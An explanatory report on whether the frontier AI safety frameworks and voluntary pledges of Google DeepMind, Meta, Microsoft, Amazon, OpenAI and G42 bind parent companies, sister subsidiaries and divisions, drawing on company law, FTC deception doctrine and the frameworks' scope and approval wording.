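# Whether an AI Lab's Safety Framework Binds Its Parent Company, Sister Divisions and Acquired Units

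## What does it mean for a safety framework to bind a company?

A safety framework is a document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Most leading developers now have one. Several belong to much larger businesses. Google DeepMind is part of Google, xAI is part of SpaceX, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon run AI units alongside social networks, office software and online shopping. What a framework is worth depends on which of the companies and teams under one owner must follow it. That depends partly on company law and partly on what "must" means.

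### What a framework contains

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is a fairly typical example. Google DeepMind first published it in May 2024 and has revised it three times, most recently on 17 April 2026. It applies to the lab's "frontier models", its most powerful general-purpose models. The framework centres on a list of Critical Capability Levels, which are levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. One concerns models that could help attackers with modest resources carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Others concern cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and models able to speed up or automate AI research itself.

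*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a staff member of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, breaks the lab's procedure into five steps. The lab identifies a risk, estimates how serious it would be without safeguards, applies safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and decides whether to accept it. Some safeguards are security measures, such as background checks on staff with sensitive access and round-the-clock incident response. The last step requires a particular person or committee with the power to decide.

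### Parents, subsidiaries and divisions

A large business is usually made up of several companies. The parent company controls the others, usually by owning most or all of their shares. Each company it controls is a subsidiary, and subsidiaries of the same parent are sister companies. Lawyers use "affiliate" for a company related to another in any of these ways, whether as parent, subsidiary or sister. The parent and everything it controls make up the group.

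Google began in 1998 as a single company. In 2015, a reorganisation put a new holding company, Alphabet Inc., above it, according to Alphabet's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. Google LLC is now a Delaware subsidiary of Alphabet, and Alphabet's other businesses, including the robotaxi operator Waymo, are Google's sister companies rather than its subsidiaries.

A division is a part of a company with its own name and managers but no separate legal existence. An acquired unit is a business that joins the group by purchase or merger. It can end up as either a division or a separate legal entity, and it may bring earlier promises with it.

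A division and a subsidiary can look identical from outside. Regal Tube, a Chicago maker of steel tubing, was a subsidiary of one company from 1955 to 1968, then a division of Lear Siegler, and from 1972 a subsidiary of Copperweld. In *Copperweld Corp. et al. v. Independence Tube Corp* (1984), the US Supreme Court found nothing in the record to show any meaningful difference between Regal Tube's operations as a division and as a subsidiary.

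The form still matters, because each company is a separate person in law. The leading authority is the House of Lords' *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd*, decided in November 1896 and usually cited by its 1897 report. In 1892 Aron Salomon, a boot and shoe maker, turned his business into a limited company. The statute required seven shareholders, so his wife and five of his children took one share each and he ended up with the other 20,001. The company failed, leaving nothing for its ordinary creditors. Its liquidator tried to make Salomon pay its debts, and two lower courts agreed that he should. The trial judge thought the company was merely Salomon under an alias. The Lords reversed both courts. Lord Macnaghten held that the company is "at law a different person altogether" from the people who set it up, even if the business is the same as before and the same people manage it and take the profits.

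The rule is no weaker when the shareholder is itself a company. In *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013), the UK Supreme Court restated that a company's rights, liabilities and property are its own, subject to very limited exceptions. Lord Sumption cited an earlier case in which a parent did not have its subsidiary's documents in its "power", for the purposes of a lawsuit, merely because it owned and controlled the group. So when a subsidiary publishes a safety framework, it makes a promise only for itself, unless something more commits its parent or sister companies.

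"Without more" leaves room for exceptions, most of them statutory. Legislatures can treat a group of companies as one unit for a given purpose, as they do for group accounts and parts of competition law. In *Copperweld*, for example, the court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, because they act as a single enterprise. Yet the jury in the same lawsuit had treated the two companies separately for other wrongs. It found that Copperweld, but not Regal, had interfered with a supplier's contract, and that Regal, but not Copperweld, had slandered a new competitor to a customer.

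Judges have also kept a narrow exception for evasion. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary of *Prest*, a court may look behind a company when someone already under a legal obligation deliberately evades it by interposing a company they control. This exception may not cover a lab that moved a risky project into a new company to escape its own framework, because it requires an existing legal obligation and a voluntary framework may not be one. American courts take a similar starting position. According to a bulletin on Mondaq, the US Supreme Court in *United States v. Bestfoods* refused to hold a parent liable for a subsidiary's acts under a pollution statute unless the corporate veil could be pierced.

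A division is not a legal person separate from its company. In a ruling available on Leagle, a New York court held that nobody could sue the Schweitzer Division of Kimberly-Clark in its own right because it was not a "jural entity". In *Container Supply Co. v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co* (1989), the US District Court for the District of Kansas held that a company's liability insurance covered its division, which had no legal status of its own. So when a division publishes a promise, the company is the only legal person that can have made it. However, the managers who published it must have had authority to speak for the company, and the company may have promised only what that one division will do.

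### Where Google DeepMind fits

Google DeepMind is a harder case than the textbook division. On 20 April 2023 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff that DeepMind and the Brain team would join forces as "a single, focused unit" (Google DeepMind, 2023). *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described DeepMind as Alphabet's and Brain as part of Google Research. "Unit" is a management term that leaves open which company the unit belongs to.

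The older British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, was still filing reports in its own name in July 2026, as DeepMind Technologies' *Published reports* (2026) show. Its directors wrote in DeepMind Technologies' *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 that the union with Brain "had no impact on the operations of the company". Its business is research for other companies in the group, which paid it £1,325 million that year. Other Alphabet companies directly employ its workforce. DeepMind Holdings Limited, another British company, owns all of its shares and has been listed as its controller in the *Persons with significant control* entry at Companies House since November 2019. Google LLC, which the accounts describe as an intermediate parent, is further up the ownership chain, and Alphabet is at the top.

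None of these filings mentions a company named Google DeepMind. Alphabet's *Subsidiaries of the Registrant* lists only three companies, but Alphabet leaves its smaller subsidiaries off that list, so the absence proves little by itself. Together with the 2023 announcement and the British accounts, the absence suggests that Google DeepMind is a management unit drawing on people and work from more than one company. Alphabet's accounting also suggests that the work extends beyond Google. Its *FAQs and General Information* puts the cost of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", outside the two segments in which Alphabet reports Google's results, and its *Item 1. Business* describes a centralised research effort whose frontier models serve businesses across the group.

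The bookkeeping shows that the lab serves the whole group, but it does not settle who made the promise in the framework, which the lab publishes under a name that matches no single company. DeepMind Technologies, despite its name, looks like a poor candidate because it is a contractor to the rest of the group. Google LLC is a more natural one, particularly as the current text refers to "Google". Whether the promise also binds Alphabet or Waymo is a separate question, and *Salomon* gives no reason to assume that it does.

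### Four senses of "bind"

Knowing which company made a promise doesn't tell us what holds the company to it. People who call a framework "binding" may mean any of four things.

The first is a statute. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both put duties on developers of the most capable models. The GovAI author notes that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents to meet those duties, while Google DeepMind appears to have kept to one. A statute binds any company that meets its definitions, whatever the company has volunteered to do, so it may bind only some of the companies in a group.

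Private law can also bind a company, through contracts and rules against misleading statements. A framework published on a website is usually not a contract, though a large customer could insist on writing it into one. A carefully drafted contract can extend across a corporate group. When Lear Siegler sold Regal Tube, for example, the sale agreement barred Lear Siegler and its subsidiaries from competing with Regal in the United States for five years. However, Copperweld's lawyer advised that the agreement did not bind a Lear Siegler officer who was setting up his own rival business. Where no contract exists, consumer and securities law may still penalise a company that tells customers or investors it follows a framework when it does not. Liability generally falls on whoever made the statement, so a sister company that never mentioned the framework has probably not misled anyone.

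A framework can also bind through internal authority, if someone in the business can use it to stop a launch. This authority follows lines of management, largely regardless of the boundaries between companies. The US Supreme Court said in *Copperweld* that a parent "may assert full control at any moment" over a wholly owned subsidiary. A framework with no legal hold on a sister company could therefore govern it in practice, if the parent's managers so ordered. According to DeepMind Technologies' *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, the company's directors delegate operational decisions to management, which takes compliance matters both to them and to Alphabet's board. That describes who receives information, but not who can stop a launch. The GovAI analysis makes the same complaint about version 3.1 of the framework, whose governance section refers to responsibilities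 and escalation procedures without identifying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Reputation is the loosest of the four. A company that breaks a published promise may lose staff, customers or the patience of legislators. Reputation can reach across a group more easily than the law does, because the damage attaches to a name and few members of the public ask which LLC is behind it. But reputation works only if somebody notices. The GovAI post is a small example. It compares the versions, notes that the latest was the only one to appear without a press release, and points out the change from "Google DeepMind" to "Google".

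### Three questions for any case

Most disputes about a framework's reach become clearer once we ask who made the promise, which models and activities it describes, and who inside the corporate group has the power to enforce it.

A hypothetical parent company, Calder, wholly owns two subsidiaries. Calder Lab trains large models, and Wren sells a homework assistant to schools. Calder Lab publishes a framework promising to test every frontier model it develops for the ability to help make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that fails until the lab has added safeguards. Wren takes a model that passed, trains it further on biology textbooks, and prepares to launch the result.

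Neither Wren nor Calder has promised anything. Calder Lab has, but its promise covers the models it develops, and whether Wren's version is one of them depends on how one reads "develops." The head of the lab can perhaps refuse to supply Wren with the next model, but she cannot order Wren to call off this launch. Calder's chief executive can easily do so, but nothing in the framework obliges him to.

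If the lab were a division of Calder, the promise would be Calder's own, and anyone with a legal claim arising from it could sue Calder. Wren would still be a separate legal entity. If Calder absorbed Wren as well, the company that made the promise would also sell the homework assistant, but it could still argue that the promise covered only the lab's models.

Or Calder could keep all three companies and have its board resolve that no company in the group may launch a model without the lab's consent. Nobody outside the group would gain a legal right from that rule. It would still stop Wren's launch for as long as the board kept it, but the board could drop it at the next meeting without telling anyone.

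Suppose, finally, that Calder acquired Wren after Wren had agreed with its schools to commission an independent test of every new version. If Calder bought Wren's shares, Wren is the same legal person as before and is still bound by the agreement. If Calder bought only the software and hired the staff, the agreement may bind only the old company, which no longer has a product to test.

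## Who signs voluntary AI safety commitments, and what does the signature cover?

Since 2023 the large AI companies have also signed several government-brokered pledges. One of them, from Seoul in 2024, required each signatory to publish a safety framework. The lists of signatories mostly give a brand name, such as "Google" or "Meta", without specifying which legal entity made the commitment.

The table shows how the five groups in question (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) appear in the main pledges.

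| Pledge | Names signed | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft (not xAI) | Where a commitment mentions particular models, only those more powerful than the "current industry frontier" |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | The organisations' own frontier models and systems |
| Hiroshima Process report to the OECD, April 2025 | Google (each organisation files its own report) | Whatever practices the organisation describes |
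| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, July 2025 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft; xAI for one chapter (not Meta) | General-purpose models for which the signatory is the provider |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Microsoft (none of the other four) | Frontier models, with shutdown mechanisms for operations "within their control" |

### From the White House to Paris

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the pledge, contains eight commitments on matters such as testing models for misuse and protecting them from theft. It refers only to "companies" and names no signatories. The names come from the announcement, and the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the trade press, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, tech giants join White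 House initiative to address AI risks* (2023) names the legal entities "Google LLC" and "Meta Platforms Inc.", which are sensible guesses that the official text doesn't confirm.

The pledge's scope clause is hard to apply today. It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of the current frontier, but leaves unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the date of each new release. If it means July 2023, the pledge covers nearly every flagship model since. If it means the release date, a company could release a strong model outside the pledge whenever a rival already had a stronger one. The companies also intended the pledge to last only until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. They did not specify whose regulations, so a signatory could argue that California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act has already ended it.

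Sixteen organisations initially signed the Seoul commitments, according to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. One was Inflection AI, most of whose staff had left for Microsoft two months earlier. The signatories promised to develop and deploy "their frontier AI models and systems responsibly". As a last resort, they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set in advance.

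The Seoul text defines "frontier AI" and defines an organisation's "home government" as that of the country where it has its headquarters, but it never defines "organisation". Samsung's entry is more exact than the others because it names Samsung Electronics rather than the whole group, which also includes companies that build ships and sell life insurance. A signatory could therefore name just one company in a group, though nothing suggests that most of them considered doing so.

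Under the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, organisations report to the OECD, an intergovernmental body, on how they follow a G7 code of conduct for advanced AI. They do not sign a list. Google (2025) filed its report under the name "Google" and described the Frontier Safety Framework as a complement to Google's existing safety practices. The report is precise about the corporate group when it describes the company's reward programme for people who find security flaws, which covers websites belonging to Google and to Alphabet's other subsidiaries. When it discusses the framework, it refers only to "our" frontier models.

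The EU Code of Practice is the most formal of the five. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The signatory is a "provider", roughly the company that develops a model and markets it under its own name. The European Commission asks in its *General FAQ* for a signature from someone with the authority to bind the provider, such as a senior executive. But the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the 21 signatories by short names, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The list includes Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company owned by Swisscom, but not Swisscom itself.

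The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the last, which matters most for severe risks. It must still obey the Act's transparency and copyright rules, but it has to prove compliance some other way.

Meta signed no part of the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act, as the trade publication PPC Land reported in July 2025. Refusing to sign did not release Meta from the Act. According to the Commission's FAQ, companies that don't sign must report the measures they have taken, and the Commission expects them to explain how those measures meet the Act's requirements. They may also face more requests for information. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter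 scrutiny and smaller fines. Signing therefore mostly affects how a company deals with the regulator. Signatories can also withdraw at any time.

In autumn 2026 the companies split between two new pledges. On 29 September several executives, including Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company is to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and form a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

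For Google, it is unclear which company's board the committee belongs to. Pichai is chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, and the directors whom outside shareholders elect sit on Alphabet's board. If the committee belongs there, the accord gives the parent company a task, even though the press described Pichai as signing for Google. The capacity in which Musk signed is even less clear. The report identifies him as the founder of xAI, "which is now part of SpaceX", but founder is not an office in either company.

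The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed six weeks later. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Google and Meta did not sign, and Amazon and xAI are not on the published lists either. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies and describes the declaration as open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the following day, lists nine, omitting the Japanese start-up Sakana AI. The wording also varies slightly. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text does not. These differences matter little in a diplomatic statement but would be unusual in a contract.

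### "Google" or "Google DeepMind"?

Wherever the company appears on these lists, it is listed as "Google", never as "Google DeepMind" or "Alphabet". However, the lab does much of the work of keeping the promise. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) presents the revised framework as a contribution to the effort begun at Seoul.

If Google LLC is the signatory, the Seoul promise covers a frontier model that a Google product team builds without the lab's involvement, which a promise by the lab alone might not. But the signature, like the framework, does not obviously commit Alphabet or Waymo. The everyday use of "Google" for the entire business is a weak basis for holding Waymo to a document it did not sign.

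Some agreements with the US government do use the lab's name. According to the newsletter Superintelligence, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, announced agreements to evaluate models before release with "Google DeepMind", Microsoft and xAI. These agreements may be closer to contracts than the pledges are, because each side has something to do. If so, it would matter which company's officer signed. Outsiders could not check the terms of another arrangement, a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models, because the administration had kept it confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to publish it.

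### Models that Microsoft licenses

Microsoft signed four sets of voluntary AI commitments, one in 2023 and the others in Seoul, Brussels and Paris. For much of that time, its best-known AI products ran on OpenAI's models. None of the four texts directly addresses whether a signatory's promises cover a model that someone else trained.

The EU Code has the narrowest coverage because it applies to providers. If OpenAI is the provider of a model, Microsoft's signature does not make Microsoft answerable for how OpenAI trained it. The Seoul commitments cover "systems" as well as models. A Microsoft assistant that runs on an OpenAI model is plausibly Microsoft's system, and Microsoft certainly deploys it. The White House text also distinguishes between models and systems. Signatories promise to publish safety reports for new model releases and to mark AI-generated images and sound from their publicly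 available systems. The Paris wording may be the broadest, because developers promised to be able to shut down model operations "within their control", which fits a licensed model on Microsoft's own servers.

So Microsoft has probably promised to deploy licensed models responsibly and to be able to switch them off, but probably not that anyone tested them during training. This leaves little uncovered while the supplier is OpenAI, which signed all four pledges itself. If Microsoft licensed a frontier model from a developer that had signed none of them, nobody would have promised anything about the training stage.

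### Why a pledge is rarely a contract

A contract normally needs an exchange, reasonably definite terms, and parties who mean to create legal obligations. The governments that announced these pledges gave the companies nothing obvious in return. The terms are loose and often use phrases like "as appropriate" and "work toward". The White House and Seoul texts describe the commitments as voluntary, and the Seoul signatories remained free to change their approach if they publicly explained why.

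The EU Code is closer to an exchange, because signatories get an easier way to show that they comply with the AI Act. But the legal duty comes from the Act, which the Commission enforces.

American courts will sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. A member of the public would struggle to show this for a pledge to test models, but a business customer that chose a supplier because of the pledge might have a stronger case.

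The Associated Press noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that the commitments did not specify who would hold the companies accountable. One candidate is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency.

### False promises and the Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and concerns something likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to show that a contract existed or that the company intended to deceive.

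The FTC has used this power against companies that broke promises they had volunteered. In 2000 it sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop that had told customers it would never share their personal information and then offered its customer list for sale. It would be easier to bring a case against an AI developer that falsely announced it had tested a model for biological risks, because the statement would be false on the day the company made it. The Hiroshima reports therefore have some legal weight that the pledges lack, because they include statements about what companies do now, such as Google's "We evaluate the models for risks such as self-proliferation". The Seoul commitments mostly describe what companies will do, and the FTC would have to show that a broken promise had misled consumers.

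The FTC might also have trouble showing that consumers cared about the Seoul commitments. People choose a chatbot for many reasons, and few will have read them. A safety claim on a product page would be stronger evidence than a company's name on a government website. Consumers also can't sue under section 5 themselves, so enforcement depends on whether the agency wants to act. Its usual first step is to order the company to stop, with civil penalties available if the company later violates the order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order.

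The FTC can sometimes pursue companies other than the one that made the claim. Under its "common enterprise" doctrine, courts may hold several companies liable together if they operate as one business. Judges look at whether the companies are under common control, share offices and staff, mix their money, advertise together, and lack any real distinction between them. In *Delaware Watch Co. v. FTC* (1964), a federal appeals court applied the doctrine to people who ran one watch business through a complicated set of related companies.

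Many of the cases involve small frauds, but the FTC has also tried the theory against a large corporate group. It sued the hotel company Wyndham over weak data security, partly because one subsidiary's privacy policy had promised better security. The parent and two other Wyndham companies asked to be dismissed from the case. In 2014 a federal judge in New Jersey refused because the FTC had alleged enough to argue that the companies formed a common enterprise. The case settled the next year, so no court decided whether they did.

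The doctrine would fit some parts of an AI lab's corporate group better than others. DeepMind Technologies works for other Alphabet companies, and those companies employ its workforce, so the FTC could at least argue that the lab and Google run one AI business. Waymo would be much harder to include because it sells rides under its own brand, and having the same parent is not enough by itself.

### Does a parent sign for everything it controls?

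Someone who sees Microsoft's name on a pledge will probably assume that all of Microsoft has agreed to it. The Seoul text supports this reading by referring to "organisations" with headquarters, which sounds like whole businesses. The pledge's purpose supports it too, because a promise never to deploy an intolerably dangerous model achieves little if the signatory can have a subsidiary deploy it instead. And a parent can keep a group-wide promise, because it can give its subsidiaries orders.

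On the narrower reading, the signature covers only the activity the text describes, and only when the signatory itself carries it out. Lawyers who want an agreement to cover subsidiaries generally say so in the text, as they did in the Regal Tube sale agreement. None of these pledges contains such wording.

The texts specify which activities are covered. The Seoul commitments, for example, apply to a Google advertising team only if it develops or deploys a frontier model. The texts don't specify which companies are covered. The broader reading, which includes affiliated companies, is more convincing for the signatory's subsidiaries than for its parent or sister companies. If Google let a wholly owned subsidiary release a model that Google had promised to hold back, it would be hard to say that Google had kept its word, even though the subsidiary itself had promised nothing.

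Governments have dealt with this problem in data privacy. The EU–US Data Privacy Framework, set up in 2023, lets American companies receive personal data from Europe if they publicly commit to certain privacy rules. Joining is voluntary, but the FTC can treat a broken commitment as deceptive. A company that joins must list the American subsidiaries its commitment covers. If the Seoul organisers had required the same, Google would have had to list the companies it was signing for.

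## What do the frameworks say about whom they cover?

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon do not list the companies that must follow their safety frameworks, although a framework has far more room for such a list than a pledge does. Google DeepMind's framework is 20 pages long and Meta's is 44. OpenAI names two legal entities, but only to divide its duties under two laws.

Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that lawmakers increasingly build these frameworks into reporting requirements. The frameworks' exact wording therefore matters more than it did when companies wrote them mainly to explain themselves.

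### Where Google draws the line

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) was the latest listed on the lab's website in July 2026. Its one-paragraph scope section covers risks and models but doesn't identify who has to follow the procedure. The rest of the text uses "we" and "our", which the lab never defines.

The glossary defines an "external deployment" as a release to "entities outside of Google" and an internal one as "restricted to Google employees". A covered model must have general abilities that "near or exceed those of other Google models", and the word "other" implies that the covered models are Google's too. A model reaches one of the Critical Capability Levels if it can do all the work of any team "at Google" that researches better AI, at roughly the same cost.

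The lab seems to have moved towards this wording on purpose, or at least consistently. The overview in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) described the framework as enabling "AI innovation and deployment". Version 3.1 changes this to "Google's AI innovation and deployment" and never mentions Alphabet.

Under these passages, the framework covers Google as a whole rather than only the lab, so it would apply to a frontier model from the Search or Cloud teams. It is unclear whether it also covers Alphabet's other companies, such as Waymo and Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. Most of what these companies build is probably too specialised to count, because the framework covers only models that "display significant generality". A drug-design model that could also help someone design a poison might therefore fall outside the framework even if Google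 were defined to include all of Alphabet.

General-purpose models are harder. Suppose Google gives Isomorphic a model that no one outside Google has used. If "Google" means Google LLC and its subsidiaries, Isomorphic is an outside entity and the handover is an external deployment. The lab would normally have to assess the model's dangerous capabilities first. If the model had reached a level at which criminals could misuse it, the lab would also have to add safeguards and have someone approve the remaining risk. However, the lab may skip the assessment for small, private releases to particular organisations if its approvers judge the remaining risk acceptable, and this exception might well apply to Isomorphic.

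If "Google" loosely means all of Alphabet, the handover counts as an internal deployment. In that case, the framework still calls for protection against theft of the model, and for extra review if staff use it for something like automating AI research, but it doesn't require safeguards against misuse.

The consequences reverse if Isomorphic trains a powerful general-purpose model. The strict meaning of "Google" leaves that model outside the framework, and the loose meaning brings it in. So neither meaning is safer in every case, and without a definition Google could in theory choose whichever suited it each time. In practice, the ambiguity matters less for most models, because the lab assesses a new frontier model before its first public release anyway. It matters most for a model that a sister company receives long before the public does, or that the public never receives.

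### Which models count

The other companies define the scope of their frameworks mainly by describing the models covered. Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025 and has apparently not replaced it. In it, Amazon promises not to deploy "frontier models developed by Amazon" above certain risk thresholds without safeguards. The main text gives no computing threshold for "frontier", so Amazon has to judge which of its models qualify. The promise also concerns public deployment, so Amazon would not obviously break it by letting a subsidiary use a dangerous model privately.

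Amazon describes its coverage more narrowly in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* response, filed with the OECD, which acknowledges that many Amazon businesses build and use AI but mostly covers the Nova family of models. That description could soon be out of date, because Amazon is scaling back several Nova models to concentrate on a new frontier-model effort, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026). The phrase "developed by Amazon" in Amazon's safety framework would cover the new models whatever Amazon called them.

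Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, defines what it covers in more detail. It applies to a new or substantially modified general-purpose model "that we are developing for deployment" if the model meets either of two tests. The first is whether Meta trained it with at least 10^26 operations. The second compares its abilities in risky areas, such as cyberattacks, with those of Meta's existing models, the most advanced models anywhere, or a model Meta has already found dangerous. Meta separates internal from external deployment much as Google does, defining an internal deployment as one "exclusively available to Meta personnel". But Meta has no sister companies, so the only doubt is whether a subsidiary's staff are Meta personnel.

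Microsoft and OpenAI both tie their frameworks' coverage to legislation. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) applies to any model subject to the frontier rules of laws such as the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Microsoft lists this scope as a change from the 2025 version, made to align with regulations. OpenAI's framework of the same title covers models that fall under the Californian or European rules. Its procedures apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, for some risks, to those it uses internally.

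A company that borrows a legal definition can't quietly narrow it. But the definition may change when legislators amend the law, and a model that falls outside all the listed laws may fall outside the framework too. OpenAI partly deals with this by keeping in force its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which does not depend on legal computing thresholds.

### Models licensed from other developers

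Microsoft, which has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, is the only one of these companies to address licensed models directly. It screens a third-party model for dangerous capabilities if it fine-tunes the model with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, a threshold few product teams would ever reach.

An ordinary Microsoft assistant running on an OpenAI model therefore seems to be outside the framework. An appendix describes the framework as governing "first party frontier model development at Microsoft", and a special rule for heavily fine-tuned third-party models would have little point if the framework already covered all third-party models. The text is slightly inconsistent, because Microsoft also promises to screen "any model" within the scope of the frontier laws. Read literally, that includes OpenAI's models, which those laws cover, but the narrower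 interpretation is more convincing. Microsoft's wider AI governance programme still applies to licensed models, but it isn't built around these severe risks.

Readers have to infer the answer for the other frameworks. Amazon's framework covers models "developed by Amazon", which excludes models from developers such as Anthropic that Amazon's cloud service also sells access to. Google's phrase "other Google models" suggests a similar limit. Meta's definition is less restrictive because it includes "substantially modified" models without specifying that Meta must have trained the original. Another company's model could therefore qualify if Meta changed it enough.

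As with the pledges, leaving out licensed models matters most when the original developer has made no safety promises of its own.

### Who approves a release

Who approves a release matters because, in practice, a framework can't apply beyond that person's authority. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists risk governance as one of four main dimensions for grading a framework, alongside how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks.

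Google's text is the least specific. An "appropriate governance function" decides whether a risky model may be released, but Google DeepMind doesn't identify it. The three-sentence governance section adds only that responsibilities are "allocated across all levels of the organization". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises both the thin governance section and the limited role for outsiders. Google involves external parties only "as needed", whereas Anthropic has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

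Because no one is named as the governance function, outsiders can't tell which units it has authority over. This is a particular problem in a group like Alphabet. A committee of the lab may have no say over a Google product team that wants to release its own model. A Google executive could overrule that team but would have no obvious authority over Waymo, while an Alphabet committee could stop both.

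Meta names two posts, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, but describes their powers inconsistently. One passage allows either of them to approve a model for deployment. Another requires the approval of the Chief AI Officer, who supervises the director, so the two passages would conflict if only the director approved. Their judgement also matters more than before, because Meta has replaced the instruction to "stop" work on models in its highest risk category with "develop with mitigations".

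At Microsoft, the "Executive Officers" responsible for its AI governance programme, "or their delegates", decide whether to launch a model. They receive a recommendation based on the judgement that the model's risk is low or medium after safeguards and that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Executive officers presumably have the authority to stop a launch anywhere in the business, but a delegate may not, because Microsoft sets no minimum rank for delegates.

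Amazon's procedure is easier to apply across a large company because it refers to whichever team developed the model rather than to a named lab. It would work just as well for a second lab elsewhere in the company. If a model exceeds a threshold, the testing team reports this to the senior vice-president responsible for the team that developed it, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. "Senior leadership" then approves the safeguards and makes a go/no-go decision. The procedure's weakness is that "senior leadership" could mean almost any top executive.

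OpenAI's governance framework requires approval but doesn't clearly name the approver, and it refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail. The governance framework is more specific about oversight. OpenAI presents important changes to the framework to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited. The Foundation is the nonprofit at the top of OpenAI's corporate structure, so at least one of the two bodies can consider the whole group.

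### A framework from a holding group

G42, based in Abu Dhabi, is a useful comparison because it describes itself as a "technology holding group". It published its framework in February 2025. A profile by the racing team Mercedes-AMG F1 lists some of its companies, including Core42, which provides cloud computing, and Inception, which the profile calls an "AI models factory".

The G42 group, rather than Inception, published the framework. In The National's *Abu Dhabi G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025), G42's group chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents it as "our commitment to AI safety". According to G42's summary, a Frontier AI Governance Board oversees compliance and investigates breaches. The summary names none of the group's companies and doesn't specify whether the board must approve each release.

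Inception is nevertheless closely involved in the arrangement. G42 built a public leaderboard of AI risks on a "Safety Evaluation Suite at Inception", the newspaper Aletihad reported. When the framework came out, Andrew Jackson was both G42's Chief Responsible AI Officer and Inception's chief executive, according to Intelligent CIO Middle East. His two roles directly connected the group's safety work to the company that builds its models, but they also made him responsible for holding back a dangerous model while he ran the business that would profit from releasing it.

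### How the six compare

The table sets out the main wording. The G42 row is based on the group's own summary.

| Framework | Company named | Models covered | Models licensed from others | Affiliates and acquired units | Who approves release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Google | General-purpose models near or above the level of other Google models | Not mentioned; the wording implies Google's own models | Not mentioned | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
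| Meta, April 2026 | Meta | Highly capable new or substantially modified models that Meta is developing for deployment | Possibly, if Meta substantially modifies them | Not mentioned, though Instagram and WhatsApp appear as products | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Microsoft | Models subject to frontier AI laws, plus heavily fine-tuned ones | Only after very heavy fine-tuning | Not mentioned | Executive Officers or their delegates |
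| Amazon, February 2025 | Amazon | Frontier models developed by Amazon | Excluded by the wording | Not mentioned, though Amazon Web Services appears often | Senior leadership, if a model exceeds a threshold |
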